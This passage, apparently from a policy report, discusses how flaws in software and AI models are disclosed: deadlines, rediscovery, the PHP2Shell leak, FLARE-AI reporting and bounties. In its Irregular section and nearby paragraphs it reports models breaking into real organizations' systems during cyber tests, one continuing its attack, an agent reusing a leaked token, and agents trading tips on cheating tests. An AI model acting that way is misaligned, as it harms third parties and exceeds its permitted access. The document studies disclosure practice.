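The result is much worse for users if patching quickly costs the vendor much more. With K sixteen times larger, the best patch date for everyone together is day 180, and a vendor under no pressure would choose day 360. Publication on day 45 still brings the patch forward to day 180, but users face four times the danger for the 135 days in between, and their total loss rises from 360d to 585d. A deadline the vendor cannot reasonably meet can therefore harm users even when it makes the vendor work faster.

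### Whether deadlines speed repairs

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to measure how publishing a vulnerability affects how soon the vendor patches it. Once a vulnerability was public, the chance that the vendor would release a patch at any given moment rose to nearly two and a half times what it had been. For a vendor with a steady 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, that would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Vendors also patched severe bugs faster, and open-source vendors were faster than others.

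This is good evidence that publicity makes vendors hurry, but less direct evidence about deadlines, which are supposed to work through the threat of publication. The bugs that became public early may also have differed from the rest in ways the records did not capture.

Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero had 1,927 reports for which a short extension was possible. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day extension, and the team published the remaining 60 without a patch. Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates, but it chose these two examples, and vendors had other reasons to improve. Still, the fix rates show that large software companies can usually meet a 90-day deadline.

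The threat to publish works only if vendors believe it. Project Zero had granted exceptions in 10 of 2,103 cases. Around June 2026, the security firm VulnCheck examined the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks bugs that its models find in other people's software. Ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without appearing, and another 168 would reach it within a month. A maintainer who noticed this would have had less reason to take the deadline seriously.

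### How often two people find the same bug

A slow fix can do harm only if someone besides the researcher and the vendor knows about the bug. Google (2015) argued that for prominent products someone else probably does, because attackers invest far more than defenders in looking for bugs, and advanced attackers often already know of the ones Google's researchers find. Google's Project Zero concedes that it cannot tell whether attackers already know of any particular bug.

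Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same software vulnerability. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 exploits for bugs that vendors did not know about, and estimated that other people would find and publish about 5.7% of a stockpile of such bugs within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers and other software, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

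The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. RAND studied exploits that their owners had kept secret, and those owners may have kept the ones that were hardest to find. RAND could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so it would have missed a second attacker who kept the bug secret. Herr and colleagues counted duplicates among bugs that people had reported to vendors, and many of those people may have been searching the same places with the same tools. Neither study measured the chance that an attacker will find a bug that a researcher has just reported.

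The difference affects how long the window should be. If rediscoveries were spread evenly over the year, RAND's rate would mean that about 1.4% of vulnerabilities are rediscovered within 90 days, and the higher rate would mean 4% to 5%. But rediscoveries seem to cluster soon after the first discovery. Herr and colleagues found that 20% of Android vulnerabilities were rediscovered within 90 days.

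These estimates also date from before AI models could search for bugs. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which models a contest between vendors, users and a hacker, concludes that disclosing vulnerabilities through updates can be the best policy only when the hacker can search cheaply for unknown ones. AI has made that condition easier to meet. In 2026 the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical bug in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that another firm, Wiz, found the same bug independently.

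*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports that a third company, the software company Chainguard, also found the bug. On October 16, one of the original researchers told Chainguard only that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard found the bug that night by giving an AI model a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. The discovery was not fully independent, since Chainguard knew which program to search and that there was something to find. We also can't estimate a new rate of rediscovery from one famous bug. But it would be rash to assume that the 2017 figures still hold for attackers who have similar tools.

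### Shorter deadlines and longer queues

The window before publication should probably shrink if other people can find the same bug sooner. Anthropic has drawn this conclusion for the bugs it finds in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces a 90-day deadline with a much shorter one for reports made from January 1, 2027. A separate policy governs reports that outsiders send to Anthropic. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* keeps the 90-day deadline.

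| | Google Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 90 days | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 days for the rest |
| Possible extension | 14 days | 14 days |
| Deadline if attackers are using the bug | 7 days, plus up to 3 | 7 days, plus up to 7 |
| Wait between patch and technical details | 30 days | Usually 30 days |

Many vendors would struggle to fix a bug within 30 days. On November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page gave fix times for 57 bugs. Vendors had fixed only 19 of them within 30 days, and the median time was 42 days. These vendors had 90 days and might have moved faster with a shorter deadline, so the figures do not prove that one would fail. Six other bugs had passed their deadlines without a fix, including five in Android or Pixel phones, which are Google's own products.

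For small open-source projects, the bigger problem is the number of reports. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about 12%. That share will rise, since patches always lag behind reports. But Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate bugs, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 94% of those. Anthropic describes this human review as the limiting step on its side. A volunteer maintainer with dozens of valid reports cannot add hours, however strong the incentive. Arora and colleagues model a vendor that could move faster but prefers not to. A deadline is a poor remedy when the vendor has no spare capacity. Anthropic plans to supply candidate patches where it can and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports.

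OpenAI is less sure that disclosure windows should shrink. In its policy on flaws it finds in other people's software, OpenAI says complex bugs may need more time, but it reserves the right to publish when the public interest requires it. In October 2026 it also proposed a five-stage process for critical bugs in widely used software. As Zorz describes it, maintainers and researchers first confirm the bug and test a fix. They then give a head start to organizations that must prepare, such as hosting companies, and bring in governments. Once the plan is settled, they include more distributors and operators, and after the patch ships they keep helping people install it. OpenAI asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long the window should be, rather than proposing a length itself.

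### How the PHP secret came out

OpenAI based its plan on the response to the PHP bug and a second critical one, known together as PHP2Shell. The response showed how hard such a secret is to keep. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, dates the advisory to August 27. The fix changed 390 files and took the maintainers until October 18, 52 days later. That was well within Project Zero's 90-day deadline but missed the one set by Anthropic's new rule, which would have expired on October 10 even with an extension. Anthropic allows for exceptional cases, and this would surely have been one.

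The PHP team planned to release the patches on October 22. On October 20, a post on the Hacker News forum revealed the two bugs' identifiers, and the security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the bugs were real. The European Union's and Britain's cybersecurity authorities issued emergency warnings (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The PHP team brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on October 21. In the meantime, people shared advice that was often wrong. According to Daubois, the most repeated emergency setting protected against only one of the two bugs.

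Chainguard shipped its own fixed versions more than six hours before the coordinated release. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other security vendors had confirmed attacks in the wild, which he believed allowed an early release. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replied that they had seen only probing and no confirmed exploit. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon saw activity four days before the patches. Adermann may still be right, since those attempts may have failed. But someone was trying three days before the public leak, so either the details had already got out or another person had found the bug.

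Barnes objects that if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo could last, because someone is always probing. That is a fair criticism of Chainguard's decision, but it does little to resolve the underlying difficulty that close to 100 vendors knew about the flaw. Project Zero by default refuses to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen such sharing cause leaks and slow down patches. OpenAI wants to tell more organizations before the patch so that they can protect more users on the day it is released. Both effects are real, and how widely to share a report before the patch depends on how many separate companies have to act before users are safe.

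Secrecy also did harm long before October. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers knew about the bug well before the public did.

### A leaking agent and a universal jailbreak

Among AI flaws, the hijacked mail agent from the previous section fits the software pattern best. Other people can find the weakness, published instructions would help attackers, and the developer can usually block the particular route by limiting what the agent may do. A related case in 2026 followed the normal course. Researchers at Zenity Labs found that a single phishing link could set up a rogue ChatGPT agent inside a company, with a real employee's access. OpenAI had dealt with the problem by June 8, before the details were published, according to a July report by the news site The Hacker News.

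The disclosure window for a flaw in an AI model can be shorter than for one in ordinary software. Project Zero waits 30 days after a patch because users need time to install it. When the developer runs the only copy of a model, a fix reaches everyone at once, so the extra month has little purpose unless other products share the weakness. The waiting period should apply only to the specific attack route, however, because agents will probably go on obeying some instructions hidden in emails, and a researcher who waited for developers to solve that general problem might never publish.

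The right time to publish a universal jailbreak is harder to determine. Many people search for jailbreaks, so someone else is likely to find the same one, but the studies of software bugs don't measure how often that happens with jailbreaks. Anthropic blocked the technique reported against Fable 5 within weeks, which suggests that a month or two is a reasonable time to give a well-staffed developer before publishing.

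Publishing too early does more harm with a jailbreak than with most software bugs. Project Zero defends publishing unpatched bugs by arguing that a typical report describes only one part of an attack, and that turning it into a working attack takes considerable skill. Anyone able to do that work could usually have found another bug. A jailbreak may need no further work, since a person with no technical skill can copy the text into a chat window. Project Zero's defense may also be weakening for software, since Lorenc acted early partly because Chainguard had needed so little effort to build an exploit.

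### Harm without an attacker

A chatbot that encourages a vulnerable user's delusions harms people through ordinary use. Keeping the flaw secret from attackers does not prevent this harm, and whether someone else will discover it does not matter, because users are already encountering it. The closest software equivalent is a bug that attackers are already exploiting, for which Google and Anthropic cut the deadline to seven days.

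Software companies can sometimes patch an exploited bug in a week, but making a model less sycophantic may require retraining, which may make it worse at something else. Developers can often respond faster by returning to an earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained publicly that the model had become far too flattering. Publicity can therefore bring a fast response to a behavioral flaw, at least when the flaw is new and the previous version is still available. A tendency that every version shares would take longer to correct.

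In the earlier model, publication forces a vendor to act because it makes each day without a patch more dangerous. For a sycophantic chatbot, publication would probably leave the daily harm unchanged, or reduce it as some users became more careful. The pressure on the developer would come instead from lost customers and public criticism. Publication would not create a period of heightened danger, so the usual reason for making the public wait would not apply.

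### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can download and run it. If a researcher finds that such a model can be made to help with a weapon, the developer can fix the next release but not the copies people have already downloaded, and users who want the dangerous behavior will keep using those.

Software has a milder form of this problem. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, pointed out that a bug is fixed for users only when they install the patch on their devices, not when one company sends it to another. Most software users want the patch and will eventually get it, but the person who most needs to be stopped from misusing an open-weight model will refuse the update. Old copies would be just as dangerous after a 60-day or 90-day disclosure window as before it, so the researcher would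 have to justify publication in some other way.

Secrecy also offers less protection when a model's weights are public. Anyone who has the weights can search for the same flaw, and the developer can't see the attempts or stop them by closing an account. Private notice can still help, because companies that run the model for customers can add filters around it, and the developer can repair the next version before releasing it. The public also has an interest in knowing about the danger, because it affects whether the developer should release the weights of a more capable model.

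Researchers have reason to hold back a finding only when the flaw is both useful to an attacker and permanent. Sycophancy in an open-weight model is permanent but not useful to an attacker, so this reason does not apply. A company choosing a model for a mental health service would benefit from knowing about the sycophancy, and could pick a different model.

### Transluce's two sets of rules

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sets different rules for security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026. A flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, is widely agreed to be undesirable, could soon cause concrete harm by giving malicious people meaningful help, and has a specific, feasible technical fix. Traditional security bugs usually qualify, as do a few safeguard weaknesses, such as jailbreaks that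 are universal or that expose dangerous cyber or biological capabilities.

Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before the public. For a publicly available system, it will generally wait no more than 60 days, unless both sides agree to extend the period and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. It may also alert other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

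Transluce decides case by case whether to publish findings about behavioral flaws and whether to give the developer notice. These flaws include sycophancy, manipulation, deception, hate speech, the sexual grooming of minors and harm to users' mental health. Transluce considers whether a specific fix is feasible or the problem is an unsolved scientific one, and whether the developer is likely to fix it within a reasonable time. It also considers whether secrecy would help or harm public safety, since publishing may help consumers choose safer products while offering little to malicious people.

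Transluce's policy has several exceptions. Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone produce chemical or biological weapons or child sexual abuse material, especially when the model has open weights and nobody can patch it. It may give the developer more detail than the public. It may withhold some test inputs even from the developer, to check whether a fix works on examples the developer has not seen. It redacts sensitive personal information where necessary. If a confidentiality agreement prevents it from following the usual rules, it promises to keep to their spirit. It may skip notifying developers that offer no safe harbor or have retaliated against researchers.

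This division is sensible, but the definition of a security vulnerability creates a problem. A universal jailbreak in an open-weight model is among the most dangerous flaws on the list, yet copies already in circulation cannot feasibly be fixed. Under a strict reading, the case-by-case rules would therefore apply instead of the security rules. The exception for dangerous information would probably keep the details private, so the outcome may be right, but a developer could not predict from the definition how much notice it would get.

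If feasibility is a test, a developer that cannot fix a behavioral flaw may also hear about it later than one that can. Project Zero has a similar rule for software. If a vendor says it will not fix a bug, the team publishes the details, because there is no patch to wait for. Project Zero believes this has made vendors assess its reports more carefully. The rule is riskier for AI, because a developer may be unable to fix a flaw for legitimate scientific reasons, and attackers may still be able to use it.

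### Publicity or private notice

Transluce's case for publicity depends on whether users can act on what they learn. A parent, a clinic or a company buying a chatbot could compare products and choose a safer one. The users at greatest risk are less likely to do this. A person who believes the neighbors are broadcasting his thoughts, and whose chatbot agrees, may not look for a study of the chatbot's flaws or accept its conclusion. The findings would have to reach him through family, doctors, journalists or regulators.

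A warning about a single product can also mislead. If a researcher finds that one chatbot reinforces delusions in 3 of 1,000 simulated conversations, users may switch to an untested one that does so in 10. Transluce's claim that publicity helps people choose safer products is therefore strongest when the researcher has run the same test on several products. The claim is a reasonable expectation, but Transluce presents it as one factor to weigh and cites no study of how users respond.

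Developers have the strongest case for notice when a finding could be misused. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that developers need a private way to tell one another about significant risks and how to reduce them, both to make models safer and to limit misuse. The first aim applies as much to sycophancy as to jailbreaks, but the second applies only to jailbreaks, and limiting misuse is what would justify withholding a finding from the public for long.

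Advance notice to the developer can still improve a report about a behavioral flaw. The developer can tell the researcher that the tested version is no longer in use, or that the test used a setting ordinary users never see. It can check the error rate against far more conversations than an outsider could run. It can also prepare help for users who depend on the product and may be upset by a sudden change. Checking facts takes days or a couple of weeks. A developer that asks for three months should be able to name something it will do for users in that time, because people will continue to encounter the flaw.

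The software norm includes a useful limit on how long a researcher waits before publishing. Transluce's rules for behavioral flaws set no such limit for cases in which it notifies the developer first. If the evidence on software carries over, a short, firm deadline would speed a correction more than an open-ended private discussion.

### Publishing the fact without the method

The decision to announce a flaw is separate from the decision to explain how to reproduce it. Project Zero began to treat them separately in July 2025. Willis announced that, within about a week of reporting a bug, the team would publish the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but withhold all technical details. The early announcement is meant to tell companies that build on someone else's component that a fix may be on its way, so that they can pass the fix on to their own users sooner.

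Chainguard's experience with PHP casts doubt on Project Zero's long-standing argument that such an announcement gives attackers almost nothing because everyone knows complex software has bugs. Chainguard heard only that something was coming in PHP, and an AI model worked out the rest that night. OpenAI warned in its October plan that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability." The risk may depend on how much the announcement reveals. An attacker learns less from a notice of one more bug in Apple's image software, where Project Zero reported dozens in 2026, than from a rumor of a rare and critical one.

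The separation works better for many AI flaws. A researcher can report that a chatbot encouraged a delusion in 3 of 1,000 conversations, describe the kind of user it affected and publish sample exchanges with private details removed. None of that helps an attacker. For a jailbreak, the researcher can publish how often it succeeded, on which models and for which kinds of harm, and keep the input itself private. Buyers can act on the success rate without seeing the input. If only the developer runs the model, users could not fix the flaw even with the input.

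Withholding the method makes a claim harder to check. Schneier complained in 2001 that vendors dismissed vague reports as unreal, and a developer could likewise dismiss a jailbreak that nobody else has seen. The researcher can give the full details to the developer and to an independent tester, who publishes only whether the method worked. The researcher can also publish a hash of the report, a short string of characters computed from its text, as Anthropic does for each finding in its ledger of software bugs. Nobody can practically recover the text from the hash, but once the report is released, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. This proves what the finder wrote and by what date, but not that the finding is correct.

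Software researchers usually publish their methods eventually, partly because other people learn from them. Project Zero credits published exploits with helping defenders detect attacks and design safer systems. AI researchers could learn from published jailbreaks in the same way, and the case for publishing a technique is stronger once a developer has blocked it on a model the developer controls. If the technique still works on an open-weight model and can be used to get help with a biological weapon, waiting will not make publication safe, and the researcher should share it only with people who need it to build defenses.

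## Who must be told when a flaw affects several models

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model often cannot tell how many other models and products share it, or which companies to notify. The researchers who found the PHP bugs at least knew which program was at fault.

### How one flaw reaches many products

Several companies might sell email assistants built on the same developer's model. If a stranger's email can hijack one assistant, similar emails can probably hijack the others. The developer could train the model to resist such instructions, and each company could stop its own assistant from forwarding email without the user's approval. A researcher who tells only one company may get one product fixed and leave the rest exposed. The researcher may not know that the products are related, because companies do not always reveal whose model they use.

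A flaw can also spread through a base model, a general model that other companies adapt by training it further on their own data. If the base model encourages delusions, a version adapted for clinics may do the same. If the original developer has published the weights, it may not know who runs the adapted versions.

Models with no common parent can also fail in the same way. A flaw is called transferable if it affects models from more than one developer. Longpre and colleagues cite 2023 research by Andy Zou and others on attack inputs that carry over from one model to another. Similar training can also produce similar behavior without an attacker. If human raters prefer agreeable answers, and several developers train their models on such ratings, each may end up with a sycophantic chatbot. These developers have no shared component to repair, so each has to measure and correct its own model.

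### What a neutral coordinator does

Software companies have long faced a version of this problem, because many products contain the same borrowed code. A researcher who finds a bug in that code can report it to a coordinator, such as CERT/CC. The coordinator checks the report, identifies the vendors whose products might contain the bug, and contacts them privately. Each vendor tests its products and replies that they are affected, unaffected or still under investigation. The coordinator passes questions between the vendors and the researcher, so that the researcher doesn't have to explain the same bug many times. It also sets a publication date, and on that date it publishes one notice listing each vendor's status. The notice can also name vendors that never replied, which gives them a reason to answer.

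Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, security researchers at Cambridge, found that one weakness in text encoding affected a wide range of programming tools. They told 19 suppliers themselves, some through outsourced bounty platforms and others through web forms or email. All 19 confirmed receipt, but only nine committed to releasing a patch. Eleven had bounty programs, and five of those paid. In *Talking Trojan* (2022), Boucher and Anderson warned that commercial bounty programs and platforms for coordinating many vendors can have conflicting incentives. The suppliers received essentially the same report, so their uneven response probably reflects differences in the suppliers and their products more than in the evidence.

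CERT/CC has begun to take on AI cases, and its staff described what they had learned in *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (Householder and colleagues, 2024). Longpre and colleagues, who include two members of CERT/CC, cite that work to show that coordinators have started bringing AI vulnerabilities into their existing procedures, but that reporting mechanisms for AI remain fragmented and inconsistent. AI researchers often do not know that CERT/CC could help them.

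Two of the coordinator's steps are harder with AI. There is no faulty line of code to search for, so each developer has to run the researcher's test on its own model, and the result may not be a simple yes or no. If one chatbot encourages a delusion in 3 of 1,000 test conversations and another does so in 1 of 10,000, the coordinator has to decide whether to call the second one affected or publish each model's failure rate instead.

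### Twelve places to send a report

A researcher without a coordinator has to use each recipient's own form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security organizations and public databases of AI failures, mostly as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including nine from AI developers and 14 academics. They found five recurring problems and designed an open-source reporting system, FLARE-AI, to address them.

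| Problem | Finding | FLARE-AI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find and their rules unclear | Three of 12 systems allow anonymous reports, and nine offer a route to publication | A sortable guide to 15 reporting systems |
| Systems accept different things and classify them differently | Some take only vulnerabilities or only incidents | All flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents are in scope |
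| Forms collect uneven information | Forms range from 7 to 53 fields | Six required fields, with up to 30 in all |
| Recipients rarely share reports | Eight of 12 have some process for coordinating with others, but they have no common machine-readable format | One report that can go to many recipients |
| Some evidence is illegal to possess | Few systems give reporters any guidance | A check at the start that directs reporters to the proper authorities |

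The three systems that allow anonymous reports are Anthropic's vulnerability form, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database. A researcher who fears retaliation from a developer other than Anthropic could still report through CERT/CC, but only if the finding is a vulnerability. CERT/CC does not list sycophancy or bias in its scope.

Reporting a flaw to each developer separately duplicates a lot of work. Suppose the mail hijack works on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A researcher who reported it to all three companies and CERT/CC, using the bug form for OpenAI, would have to fill in 30 or 31 required fields, many of them with the same facts. The researcher might reasonably stop after the first form. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

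Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms have a question about whether the reporter has published the finding or soon will. Recipients told the researchers that they need this information to decide what to handle first. It matters more when several companies are involved, because one company may be planning a three-month repair while the reporter has promised another company that they will publish in 30 days.

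### From the first question to routing

FLARE-AI's form has eight steps. A researcher reporting the mail hijack would begin with three yes-or-no questions. One is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, and if it does, the ordinary process ends. The other two are whether harm has already happened and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. Those two answers determine which of four types the report is. The hijack has worked only on a test mailbox but would be useful to an attacker, so the researcher would file a vulnerability report. If a model had encouraged a user's delusion and the user had been harmed, with no attacker involved, it would be an incident report.

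The researcher then gives optional contact details and selects the affected systems. The form shows the policies that apply to those systems, so the researcher can point to a rule the behavior may break. The researcher next enters the kinds of harm, a description and the evidence. Questions about an attacker's methods appear only when an attacker is plausible. Researchers can choose "unknown" when they cannot identify the model behind a product.

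The form has separate ratings for severity to an individual and to society. Academics had pointed out during the consultation that sycophancy can look minor in one person's conversation but be serious across a large population. With a single scale, the reporter would have had to choose between the two.

In the last step, the researcher can download the report in a format that other organizations' software can read. FLARE-AI also suggests recipients based on the systems and harms the researcher has named, and can send the report to any the researcher selects. The choices include dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases.

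FLARE-AI removes much of the paperwork of reporting a flaw to several companies. By default it does not store reports on its servers, so an attacker who broke into them should not find a collection of unfixed flaws. But this also means that no one at FLARE-AI manages the case afterward. Five developers may receive the same report and plan five different publication dates, and the researcher still has to get them to agree on one unless CERT/CC or another coordinator takes the case.

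The evidence for FLARE-AI is limited so far. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed confusing terms and added missing options. CERT/CC, MITRE and several developers helped shape the design, and some organizations promised to connect their systems to it, which matters because reports are of little use if nobody reads them. Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination, which they leave to future work. They also compared the forms using criteria they wrote themselves. FLARE-AI covers 22 of their categories of information, but an existing framework from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, already covered 21.

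### One test environment, four announcements

In 2026 a single fault affected four of the largest AI developers, and the public heard about it in pieces. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for developers before release, was running exercises in which a model tries to break into a fictional company. A misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the internet, and some models broke into the systems of real organizations. Irregular was a contractor, not an outside researcher, but the case shows that news of a flaw can reach the public in pieces when it concerns several competitors and no one is responsible for announcing it.

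The main dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a post by OpenAI (2026), and a letter about Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Google's dates come from Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Earliest known break-ins by Anthropic's models, followed by three by Google's Gemini | Anthropic; Sabin |
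| July 23–24 | Anthropic reviews its test records and finds three incidents | Anthropic |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organizations | Anthropic |
| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its account | Anthropic |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes its account | OpenAI |
| August 5 | Meta discloses its case | Office of Senator Blunt Rochester |
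| September 18 | Google confirms its three cases | Sabin |

Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, so private notice went out quickly once Anthropic had found the problem. Anthropic had begun looking only because OpenAI disclosed a separate incident on July 21, in which its models broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's public disclosure thus led a competitor to discover a fault that several other companies shared.

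Public notice was much slower. Google confirmed its cases 50 days after Anthropic's post, and only after the press had reported them. Google did not think the break-ins required public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). Meta had promised a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

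The delay probably did little to expose further victims. Irregular disabled the affected test and says it fixed the problem before the first announcement and made sure the affected parties were notified. The delay mainly harmed public understanding. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the story was about managing a supplier with a faulty test environment, rather than about what AI can do. Readers who saw only the separate announcements could easily have concluded that four developers had lost control of four models.

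The link was partly public. Cyber Daily reported that Irregular had told Reuters in August that Meta's case was the "exact same" issue Anthropic had disclosed. But Irregular, which had the clearest view of the whole problem, waited to publish its own full account. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", out of respect for their processes. A contractor has good reason to do this, because those customers pay for its work.

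Irregular describes one underlying issue and attributes it to a single test scenario, in which the fictional company's name matched a real internet domain. That fits OpenAI's case and one of Anthropic's, but Anthropic describes three different scenarios. In another of them, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The models also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, while a newer research model stopped. Because the models behaved differently after the same fault gave them internet access, a joint notice would have needed a shared explanation of the fault and a separate account from each developer, much like a CERT/CC notice with its list of vendors.

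SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's first search missed a batch of test records and that the company found a fourth incident in August, while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR was to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, with access to records and staff, under an agreement that Anthropic described as initially lasting eight weeks. That investigation covers only Anthropic, whereas an investigator with the same access to all four developers could have compared how their models behaved under the same conditions.

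The UK government's AI Security Institute handled a similar problem differently that summer. It noticed unusual activity during model tests on July 28, told OpenAI on August 3 and published the next day. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of them, OpenAI's model reused an access token that Anthropic's agent had left in public. The institute could see both sides of this in its own records. Publishing one account was also easier because the institute is a public body and does not depend on the developers' fees. However, OpenAI had only a day to check its part, and a smaller company might have struggled to respond in time.

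### How many incidents to count

Public incident databases can connect cases that companies announce separately, but here they did so inconsistently. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) puts the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases in one entry. The OECD also lists the Meta case separately, as *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), and so does the AI Incident Database, as *Muse Spark 1.1*.

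A database can reasonably record a shared fault as one incident or as a separate incident for each company. Separate entries help a user investigating Meta's model find Meta's case, while a single entry shows someone studying faulty test environments that several cases had the same cause. But a researcher who counts entries could count the same events as one failure or as three or four. Databases could avoid this by giving the shared fault its own identifier and linking each company's incident to it.

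### The case for a clearinghouse, and its costs

Majumdar and colleagues recommend coordination centers that receive reports and route them by tag. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to those that affect cybersecurity. A researcher would then send one report without needing to know every company that had built on the model. A center could also notice when five people had reported the same flaw in five products.

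The most obvious risk of telling more companies is a leak. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 4% for four companies and 63% for 100. In practice, the risks are neither equal nor independent, but the number of recipients clearly matters. A clearinghouse that stored the reports would also become an attractive target for attackers. It could reduce the danger by sending full details only to companies that can fix the flaw and telling the others only what they need to protect their users.

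Waiting until every company is ready can also delay publication, since the slowest company determines the date. A coordinator can avoid this by setting a deadline at the start and publishing then even if some companies aren't ready. For a behavioral flaw such as sycophancy, where developers need only a short time to check the facts, the coordinator could publish the results for all the companies together, so that none suffers just because the researcher tested its model first.

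Developers might also run the clearinghouse in their own interest. They have the staff and technical knowledge it would need, and could use their influence to narrow the definition of a reportable flaw or lengthen the period of secrecy. Longpre and colleagues warn that smaller developers may find it harder to connect to a system of machine-readable reports, which would give large companies a further advantage. Independent funding, published deadlines and seats for outside researchers on the governing body would help, but the clearinghouse would still need technical assistance from developers.

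Competition law is a related worry, because rivals that meet to discuss a flaw might also discuss release dates or agree that none of them will publish. A neutral coordinator can limit this risk by collecting each company's answers separately and sharing only the facts needed to fix the flaw. This also helps the researcher, because the developers cannot settle the publication date among themselves.

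The Frontier Model Forum offers a narrower arrangement. Its members, who include all four companies in the Irregular case, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about certain flaws and threats. This is the kind of private channel between developers that Anthropic has called for. However, a researcher who reports to one member cannot easily find out whether the others have received the report, and companies outside the forum may hear nothing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions the forum in its published account of the Irregular case.

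Governments have focused on receiving incident reports. Longpre and colleagues point to reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act and to the OECD's common framework, which countries such as the Netherlands use to share information internally. Reporting an incident to a regulator does not ensure that other developers whose models have the same flaw learn of it. FLARE-AI does not fill this gap directly, because it does not prepare reports in the form that regulators require.

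After its agents had taken over a wiki site to trade tips on cheating in tests, OpenAI argued in September 2026 that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). It had promised in August to set clearer notification processes with its outside testers and to convene other developers, evaluators and national AI institutes. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as test transcripts. Developers could go further without waiting for a new institution by writing into each tester's contract that when a fault affects several customers, the tester will notify all of them at once and publish a joint account by a fixed date.

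## What bounties pay for

A developer pays a contracted tester such as Irregular for its time, regardless of what the tester finds. An outside researcher usually earns money only through a bug bounty, which pays nothing for a search that fails. The kinds of reports a developer will pay for therefore affect which flaws outsiders look for.

### What a developer gets for the money

A bounty attracts people who would otherwise have little reason to look. OpenAI opened its first bounty, for security bugs, in April 2023, with rewards of $200 to $20,000. Outsiders found 14 vulnerabilities within about a day, according to Fortune (2023). Most rewards were between $200 and $300, but one of $6,500 raised the average to $1,287.50. HackerOne's totals up to March 2016 imply an average of about $335 per bug fixed. These sums exclude the salaries of the people who check the reports.

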